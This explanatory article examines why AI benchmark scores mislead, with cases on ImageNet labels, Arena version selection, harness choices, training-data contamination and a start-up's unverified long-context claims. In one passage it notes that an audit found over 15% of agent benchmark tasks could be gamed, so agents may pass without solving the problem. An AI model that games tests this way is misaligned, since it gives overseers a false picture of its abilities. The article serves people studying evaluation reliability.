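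Rankings also carry over outside vision, though not perfectly. The 2026 study of agents as teammates ranked 25 entries on public tasks and again on held-out ones, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 between the two rankings, so about 280 of the 300 possible pairs came out in the same order. *SHELF* (2026), a test built on synthetic library material, ranks 24 models that turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. Its rankings resemble those from two collections of real texts, but the rankings from the two real collections are closer to each other, with a correlation of 0.958. A ranking is less useful when the test differs more from the material a reader cares about.

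Small leads are the least likely to hold on new test data. The model that ranked fourth on the original ImageNet images, only 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new ones.

### When a test stops telling systems apart

A test can rank systems only when their scores differ by more than chance would explain. On MNIST, a test of handwritten digit recognition, the best methods make about 13 mistakes, with a standard error of nearly 4, so a system that makes 13 mistakes is practically tied with one that makes 18. Neural networks passed 99% accuracy on MNIST in the 1990s. A new system would probably score high on it whether or not it did well on harder tasks, so a high score should not change anyone's opinion of the system.

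Engineers call such a test saturated. Much harder tests become saturated too, and in September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index of model ability for that reason.

The best scores on ImageNet have stalled well short of 100%. CoCa has the highest top-1 accuracy in OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, 91.0% in May 2022, and was still at the top of Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* in May 2026. Both are volunteer or commercial collections of other people's results and may have missed an entry. But the best score was already 90.2% in March 2020, so progress has clearly been slow.

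Problems with the labels account for much of the remaining 9%. Trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. A third of the images contain objects from more than one class, and 3.8% contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

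Someone who always named the right object could therefore score no more than about 88% on the original labels, yet the best models score 91%. The figures that Volkov and colleagues give for EVA-02, the strongest model they tested, imply that it repeated the wrong label on at least a third of the mislabelled images that contain some valid class. It probably learned the labellers' habits from the training images, which came from the same process.

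These errors also distort comparisons. On the images with a valid class, correcting the labels raised EVA-02's score only from 91.33% to 91.38%, but it raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. On the old labels, EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet labels, led SigLIP2, which was trained on pictures with captions, by 87.1% to 85.8%. On the new labels, SigLIP2 is slightly ahead, 88.4% to 88.2%. The new labels are very likely more accurate, though the annotators were not experts on animal species and saw suggestions from AI models. The scoring is also more lenient because it accepts any object in the picture.

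Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels all got wrong. A higher score would have to come from these images. Among those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model had recognised. A model that starts to match the labels on the rest may only be getting better at predicting labelling mistakes.

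When models saturate a test, its successor often consists of the questions they still get wrong, which include mislabeled pictures as well as hard ones. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a test built this way, have no correct label among the accepted answers. By contrast, Peychev, Müller and colleagues noted in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models already scored above 95% on improved ImageNet label sets, which suggests that they had nearly saturated the original test.

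### How the choice of tests changes a ranking

Many people look only at an index that combines several tests into one number. One widely quoted example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every model itself under the same conditions and takes a weighted average of the results.

In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entered the index in fourth place with 55 points (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), three behind the leader. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of the index, which removed three tests, added two and replaced or revised three more. Kimi now had 46 points, 12 behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kimi had fallen to ninth place without any change to the model.

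The new and revised tests in the index account for a good part of the fall. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the added tests, has 15% of the weight. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 59% of its tasks and Kimi 34%, and 15% of that 25-point difference is almost 4 points. The revised exam HLE-Diamond has 10% of the weight. Claude scored 68% on it and Kimi 37%, which adds about 3 more points.

Pearl suggests that Kimi did worse partly because tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder to prepare a model on questions available online. He also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believes that Chinese laboratories have not made mathematics and science a priority. The scores fit Hsu's explanation somewhat better, because Kimi's gaps were widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are not in the private 60%. But Terminal-Bench-Science is only at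 version 0.1, so Moonshot may have had little time to prepare for it.

Kimi still had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Its score of 67% has a standard error between 3 and 6 points, because Artificial Analysis uses only 66 tasks and gives each model three tries at each. Even so, a company that wants an agent for command-line work would have good reason to try Kimi, though other models rank higher on the index. Six models each lead at least one of the nine tests.

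A model's effort setting matters as much to its score as the choice of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 35 points at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, for about ten times the cost per task. That 23-point range is nearly twice the gap between Opus and Kimi. Opus kept first place for only a day, until Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon with 59 points and mentioned the ranking in the second sentence of its announcement. Both versions of the index rank models by one firm's view of which tasks matter, so neither gives the true order. The current version gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

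### Whether a test measures what it is named for

Calling such an average "intelligence" is a further claim. Psychologists have long asked for evidence of how well personality and intelligence tests measure what they are supposed to measure, which they call construct validity. Bean and colleagues asked the same of AI benchmarks. Their 29 expert reviewers read papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

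These figures are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A test may also measure its target well even if its designers never checked. But the reviewers defined evidence generously, counting designers' own suggestions that their test captured users' needs better.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use to test language models. Competitors may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model may do very well on them and still fail on the same kind of problem with larger numbers. A reader who saw only a high score for "mathematical reasoning" would not expect that failure.

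The scoring rule can cause the same trouble. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". Under ImageNet's top-5 rule, a program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is marked right. One that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, although its guesses would be sensible for a dog on a street. ImageNet is still better supported than most tests, because its rankings hold up on other picture collections.

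Tests of agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of just answering questions, can fail an agent that solved the problem or pass one that didn't. Bercovich (2026) draws on experience as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench to describe both errors in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*. An agent may solve the problem but fail because it put a dollar sign where the checking program expected a plain number, so the task measured only whether it followed a format. Bercovich also reports that an audit of five public benchmarks for such agents found that over 15% of the tasks could be gamed. He advises designers to read the logs of failed attempts to see whether the task was hard or unfair. Engineers who doubt a score can read the logs of successful attempts, if they are public, to see whether the agent solved the problem.

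## Scores that companies report about themselves

In most announcements, the developer has run the standard benchmarks itself. Readers worry about the choices it made beforehand, such as which tests to report, which version of the system to enter, what software to run it with and what to put in the training data. Each of these choices can raise a score without anyone making a false statement. Few readers suspect the developer of inventing results.

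### Which tests to report

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, measured how widely companies differ in the benchmarks they highlight. They read the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned, merging variants of the same test. They left out the longer technical documents that often accompany a release because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they named 231 different ones.

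Of those tests, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Readers can't use any of the 146 to compare the scores that different developers reported.

Few tests were widely used. Baack and colleagues ranked them by the square root of (number of developers × number of releases), so that a company with many releases could not push its favourite test up the list. A test highlighted in 40 releases gets 20 points if ten companies highlighted it, but about 6 if only one did. The top three were, in order, AIME 2025, a mathematics competition; GPQA Diamond; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the releases analysed, and the tenth most common test appeared in 24.5%.

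These percentages make announcements look more idiosyncratic than they are, because they count tests rather than scores. A test that appears once contributes one score, while AIME 2025 contributes dozens. Based on the distribution that Baack and colleagues report, the 89 one-off tests supplied at most about 13% of the highlighted scores. Some one-off tests are also justified, since a model that handles sound needs tests that a text model doesn't.

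Companies also choose what to call the ability a test measures. LiveCodeBench's designers describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning". xAI first listed it under coding and later under "cost-efficient intelligence".

A company can also report many scores and put the best ones first. OpenAI opened its launch page for GPT-6 Astra with three tests on which the model scored between 98% and 100%. The tables much further down include Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, on which Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. OpenAI deserves some credit for including the comparison, but most people who heard about the launch will have heard only the first three scores.

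### Which version to enter

In April 2025 Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick, and its entry on the Arena leaderboard ranked near the top. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, works by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also used to rank players in sports and online games. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

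1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

Meta had tuned the model on the Arena leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", for conversation, and it was a different version from the one Meta had released. Arena's organisers wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the released version, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

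LeCun, who had attacked Vicarious in 2013 for testing itself on its own data, was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that, on leaving the company, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account may be second-hand, since he said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

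In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled Arena's contests between January and March 2025 and identified the company behind each unnamed model. They found 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from a university. Arena published a score only for the version the company later released. Singh and colleagues argue that this lets a company enter many versions and publish the luckiest.

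The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose a company enters ten versions that are in fact equally good, so that their scores differ only by chance. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard errors above the middle. The chance that all ten scores fall below that point is Φ(z)^10, which equals one half when

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933, so z ≈ 1.5

The best score of the ten therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high, and its average excess is 1.54. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors for two versions, about 2.0 for 27 and about 2.25 for 50, so most of the benefit comes from the first few versions.

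If each version gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, its win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Each percentage point equals about 7 Arena points, so the standard error of the score is a little over 6 points. The best of ten equally strong versions would score about 10 points too high, and the best of 27 about 13. A false lead of 13 points corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52%, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

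Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena's leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher of two scores still benefits from that noise.

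The two sides disagree more seriously about how large the gain can be. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's own simulation gave about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the estimate above. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the dispute, explains most of the difference. Singh and colleagues' simulated versions differed in true quality, so much of the 50 or 100 points comes from finding a better model rather than one that scored higher by chance. Arena considers helping developers find their better models a service to them.

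Arena also collects new votes after a model's release, which reduces the effect of early luck. If a model's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes and 27,000 unbiased votes follow, the error shrinks to about 1 point. After the dispute, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

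Arena therefore has the stronger argument about luck, but its critics have a good point about incentives. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response ignored the cherry-picking, which rewards companies for tailoring models to the leaderboard and hides how their other versions did. A version chosen because Arena's voters like it may be better only at pleasing those voters. Llama 4 is the clearest case. New votes on the experimental version would not have corrected its score, because the votes accurately rated that version while the public was getting a different model.

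### Which harness to use

A harness is the software and settings around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. It can affect a score more than the model does. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on the video-game test ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, confirms that score but also reports 62.7% for the same model on the same games with a different harness.

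The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model plays turn by turn and has to write down anything it will need later. The 99.9% comes from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, which uses two OpenAI features. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the other, called compaction, condenses a session when it grows too large. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

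| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness. In the standard harness, the model presumably spent much of its effort repeating what it had worked out a few moves earlier.

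OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra in its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and stated that the changes did not specifically target this test. The same row of its table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a large improvement. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the misleading comparison. OpenAI's page gives no score for Sol in the new harness, so readers can't tell how much of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the model.

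Other companies' models can gain from a better harness too. OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took the same model from that score to clearing every level. The table shows a gap of 70 points between the two models, but with a good harness for each there may be almost none.

The higher score is legitimate in one sense. Any developer building on Astra can use the two features, and ARC Prize ran the test itself on games it doesn't publish. A score from a harness written for particular games would be less legitimate. When ARC Prize and Duke University tested the older model Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness, it scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize now reports the adapter and standard scores separately. Customers choosing a product will care more about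 the adapter score, while researchers comparing models will care more about the standard one.

A company can also choose which effort setting's score to report. OpenAI's page carries the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", which Fortune (2026) highlighted. According to The Next Web, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's table shows 98.6% for the adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI appears to have switched to the higher score. The difference is trivial here, but when a model's scores vary as widely as Astra's do in the standard harness, the best setting's score could be much higher than a typical one.

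Fortune also compared archived copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. As The Next Web summarises them, Astra's score on an internal hallucination test (where lower is better) went from 4.2% to 2% within the day and later back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Some changes favoured competitors or older models. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, at a reasoning setting that OpenAI doesn't sell. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and configurations.

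Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies training and test data, told Fortune that scores routinely move in the last hours before a launch. An outsider therefore needs to know the configuration and the number of questions to interpret a change. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that OpenAI's technical document doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. If there were 500, a rate of 4.2% would be 21 errors, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 2% would be 10 errors. A drop from 4.2% to 2% would then be hard to attribute to chance, but with 100 questions it could easily be due to chance.

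### Test questions in the training data

A developer can make all of these choices fairly and still report an inflated score if the training data contained test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. Contamination rarely requires intent to cheat, because language models are trained on a large part of the public internet, which includes the questions and answers to many shared tests.

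SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed because its tasks come from 12 public projects, so the original fixes, the discussion around them and the release notes are all online. It is a set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, the test on which Cognition had reported Devin's score. OpenAI had experts select them from 1,699 candidates in 2024 to remove unfair ones. For each task, the model is given a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests.

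OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first sign of a problem was that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from around version 4.1 of Django, the public project used in the task.

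OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more systematically. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 rounds, varying the approach to draw out details. Another model graded how much each answer revealed. All three questioned models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Gemini, given little more than a task's ID, reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

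GPT-5 had the solutions while it questioned the models, so it could have revealed some of them. OpenAI checked for this with another model and had people review the strongest examples. The results are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised the scores, and OpenAI published no estimate. It did find that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

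Many of the tasks were also unfair. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions because a function had the wrong name. If all 82 were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, an honest programmer could score at most 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so little further improvement was possible without memory or lucky guesses.

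OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best scores on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken too and withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks were impossibly strict, while others had tests so lenient that incomplete solutions passed, so the flaws could raise or lower a score. OpenAI competes on these tests and is hardly a neutral judge, but it published task names and examples that anyone can look up.

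A simpler way to look for contamination is to test the model on questions written after its training ended. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a version built from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. It kept its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or 11.5% at the setting that OpenAI doesn't sell. The drops strongly suggest contamination, but the newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit, just as the new ImageNet photographs were harder to recognise.

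Keeping the questions private helps more. ARC Prize tests leading models on a set of games that it calls semi-private and doesn't publish. It has to send the games to the companies' servers to run the models, so it requires the companies to agree not to keep them. ARC Prize also watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private games, because a change in the gap may mean that the semi-private games have leaked. Organisers who publish their questions sometimes add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps keep the questions out of training data only if developers filter for it.

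Filtering can't stop a developer from training on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a test made of 500 Arena-style requests, but helped little on other kinds of task. Arena objected that an AI judge, rather than human voters, scores this test. That makes the exact figures less relevant to the leaderboard, although Singh and colleagues note that Arena-Hard results correlate very closely with the leaderboard's. Larger companies have the most Arena data to train on, since Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it.

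### How often the scores hold up

One direct check, however, suggests that self-reported scores are often accurate. The research group Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its results with the published scores. Epoch AI also built the FrontierMath test with funding from OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's rerun | Difference |
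|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Every published score was within three points of the score Epoch AI measured. The standard errors of Epoch AI's reruns were between 2 and 3.2 points, and no difference came near two standard errors, the threshold for a significant discrepancy. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

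Epoch AI's criterion was rather lenient, because a developer could have overstated a score by four to six points without standing out. GPQA Diamond has fewer than 200 questions, and most of the standard error probably comes from which questions were chosen. But both runs used the same questions, so much of that uncertainty cancels out. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's. Six of the seven scores that developers did publish were higher than the rerun, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Developers may therefore tend to report slightly high scores, but the difference is far too small to change anyone's view of a model.

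Epoch AI's comparison is good evidence against the suspicion that companies make up their numbers or report runs that nobody else could match. Even Llama 4 Maverick's score held up reasonably well, despite what Meta had done on Arena the same month. But GPQA Diamond is about the easiest kind of test to reproduce. Its questions are multiple choice and require no tools or memory of long sessions, so a harness can do little to improve the score. An outsider rerunning ARC-AGI-3 could have matched OpenAI's 99.9% or missed it by 37 points, depending on which harness they picked.

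Rerunning a test can't detect contamination either. A model that has memorised the answers will get them right for Epoch AI as well as for its maker, so the two scores will agree. The comparison also leaves out the tests that companies chose not to report. It includes only one model per developer, from 2023 to 2025, on one of the most widely used tests. An engineer can reasonably believe a company's GPQA score to within a few points and still want to know what the company left out of its announcement.

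## Checks by outsiders

Most claims that engineers argue about are harder for outsiders to check than a GPQA score. The weakest outside check is a tester the company has hired to run tests it has agreed to. A tester with private questions is better, and opening the system to the public is usually better still. Released weights or code let people examine the system on their own machines. The strongest check is for other people to rebuild the system from its published description and get the same result.

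### A hired tester

In May 2026 Subquadratic, a Miami start-up, announced SubQ, a language model with a context of 12 million tokens, or about 9 million English words. A model's context is the text it can take in at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. The leading models of the time had contexts of about 1 million tokens. Subquadratic also claimed that at 12 million tokens SubQ needed almost 1,000 times less computation for attention than other leading models.

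Attention is the step in which a language model works out which parts of a text bear on which others. In the standard form, dense attention, the model compares every token with every other token. A text of n tokens takes about n² comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. SubQ uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only a limited number of selected tokens. If that number stays fixed as the text grows, doubling the length only doubles the work. The hard part is choosing the right tokens without too much computation, because scoring every pair to choose them already takes n² work.

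Subquadratic published three scores when it announced its SubQ model. *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model*, a VentureBeat article copied on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, compares them with rivals' scores. SubQ solved 81.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 95% on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks from Nvidia, against 94.8% for Opus. On MRCR v2, in which a model has to find several passages scattered through a long text, it scored 65.9%, behind GPT-5.5's 74%.

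None of these scores tested the main claim, that SubQ can handle 12 million tokens. The RULER texts had 128,000 tokens, about 1% of that length, and the bugs in SWE-bench also require far fewer than 12 million. A one-point lead on 500 coding tasks is weak evidence, and OpenAI had dropped that test three months earlier. The scores did suggest that SubQ was a capable ordinary model, which matters because earlier attempts to reduce the computation that attention requires often made models worse. There was very little evidence for the 12-million-token claim. Harvey (2026), in *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*, reported 92% recall at that length, but gave no sample size or description of the test.

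Researchers objected within hours. Will Depue, who used to work at OpenAI, guessed that SubQ was an existing open model, Kimi or DeepSeek, with sparse attention added. Alexander Whedon, Subquadratic's technology chief, confirmed that the company had started from open-source weights. SubQ may owe much of its coding score to that starting model, though this doesn't count against the attention method. Depue also wrote that the claimed scaling and the speed-ups "don't seem to line up". A developer asked why a company with such a cheap model would restrict access to it. Others complained that the benchmarks were cherry-picked. The company had run each one only once because of the cost. SubQ's research version had scored 83 on MRCR, 17 points more than the version an outside party had verified.

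The commentator Dan McAteer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, or "AI Theranos", a reference to the fraudulent blood-testing company. The researcher John Rysana thought fraud very unlikely and called it "just subquadratic attention done well". The company Magic had already announced a 100-million-token model with a similar 1,000-fold saving in August 2024, but by early 2026 there was no public sign of anyone outside Magic using it.

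Subquadratic hired Appen, a firm that sells data and evaluation to AI developers. In the first of two briefs, *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) compared SubQ's attention with FlashAttention-2, a fast, widely used program for dense attention. They ran both on the same type of Nvidia chip and averaged five timed runs at each input length. Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) gives the times, which match Appen's at 1 million tokens.

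| Length of text in tokens | Dense attention | SubQ's attention | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 0.32 s | 0.047 s | 6.9× |
| 256,000 | 1.27 s | 0.094 s | 13.5× |
| 512,000 | 5.23 s | 0.190 s | 27.5× |
| 1 million | 21.41 s | 0.381 s | 56.2× |

Doubling the text length roughly quadruples the time for dense attention and roughly doubles it for SubQ's attention, as the company had claimed. These results are more even than the launch figures (7.2, 13.2, 23.0 and 52.2), so they probably answer part of Depue's complaint. They are good evidence that SubQ's computation grows in proportion to length, up to 1 million tokens.

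The 56-fold speed-up doesn't mean that SubQ answers questions 56 times faster. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh call it an end-to-end figure, but Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) specifies "a single attention layer". A language model has dozens of layers, and each does other work besides attention. If attention takes up a share a of a model's running time, making it 56 times faster speeds up the whole model by

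1 / ((1 − a) + a/56)

The whole model would run about 15 times faster if attention takes 95% of the running time, and under 5 times faster if it takes 80%. At 1 million tokens, attention probably takes up nearly all of a dense model's time, so the real gain could still be large. Short texts get no speedup, because SubQ's method only breaks even with dense attention at around 16,000 tokens.

In its first brief, Appen also declares its independence and states that it had access only to Subquadratic's API, the interface through which programs send text to the model. That can't be true of the timing, because nobody can count the operations inside a program through an API. A later copy, Appen's *Technical Benchmark Brief*, limits the statement to "benchmarks", which makes more sense. Appen also measured 86.2% on MRCR, using 100 of the longest items. Subquadratic does not appear to have explained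 the rise from 65.9%, which is far too big to be chance.

On 16 June Subquadratic released a model card, a developer's description of a model and its test results, for a new version called SubQ 1.1 Small. In the card, titled *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues explain that they took an existing open-weight model, replaced its attention and trained it further, mostly on texts of 1 million tokens. They don't name the original model, and they call the mechanism of the new attention "outside the scope of this report", although that mechanism was what the skeptics wanted to see.

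The model card includes a test at 12 million tokens. The company hid a long random identifier in each of 50 long texts and asked the model to return it. SubQ got all 50 right at 1 million and 2 million tokens, and 49 of 50 (98%) at 6 million and 12 million, though a figure caption in the same document gives 100% at every length. A score of 49 out of 50 gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is above about 91%.

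Appen's second brief, *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026), reports the same 98% at 6 million and 12 million tokens. This contradicts Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026), which reported that Appen had tested only up to 2 million. However, the brief attributes the result to "the nano variant of the model", whereas Ramirez and colleagues attribute it to SubQ 1.1 Small. The test also required finding only one fact, which is the easiest kind of retrieval. In Appen's May tests at 128,000 tokens, SubQ always found the fact when there was only one, but scored only 68% on the hardest task, which had eight keys. Nobody has published a score on that kind of task at 12 million tokens.

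Subquadratic calculated the figure of almost 1,000 itself. Ramirez and colleagues report that SubQ attends to 0.13% of token pairs at 12 million tokens, or about 1 in 770. Multiplying their 64.5-fold saving at 1 million tokens by 12 also gives about 770. A 770-fold saving would still be remarkable, but "almost 1,000" is generous rounding. The saving is also measured against dense attention, whereas some rivals already use sparse methods. Subquadratic calculates that its advantage over the method used by the Chinese company DeepSeek is 17-fold at 1 million tokens and 191-fold at 12 million.

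The table lists the company's main figures and what Appen's two briefs contain on each.

| Claim | Measured by Appen? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 56 times faster | Yes, May | One attention layer, 1 million tokens, compared with dense attention |
| 62.8 times fewer operations | Yes, May | Attention only, 1 million tokens |
| 95.6% on RULER | Yes, May | 128,000 tokens |
| 86.2% on MRCR | Yes, May | 512,000 to 1 million tokens, 100 items |
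| 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified | Yes, May | Coding tasks of ordinary length |
| 98% at finding one fact | Yes, June | 6 million and 12 million tokens, 50 items each, "nano variant" |
| 89.7% on LiveCodeBench | Yes, June | 1,055 problems, right on at least one of four tries |
| Almost 1,000 times less attention computation | No | Calculated for 12 million tokens |

Appen's work was useful, and Subquadratic deserves credit for paying for it. But a client chooses what the tester tests, and it can stop hiring a tester whose results it dislikes. Subquadratic's June announcement says Appen verified all its benchmark results, including 85.4% on GPQA Diamond and 13% on a test of office work in finance, but Appen's summary gives figures only for retrieval and coding. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* says the company "finally has the receipts". It also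 quotes Depue's view, which was the better one in June, that the company may have built something useful but that "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim".

### A tester with private questions

Appen used public tests, so a model could have met some of the questions in training. Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to avoid this. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems whose answers a computer can check, and Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems off the internet. When Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them.

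On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark developed by Epoch AI. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have been more open. He said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch.

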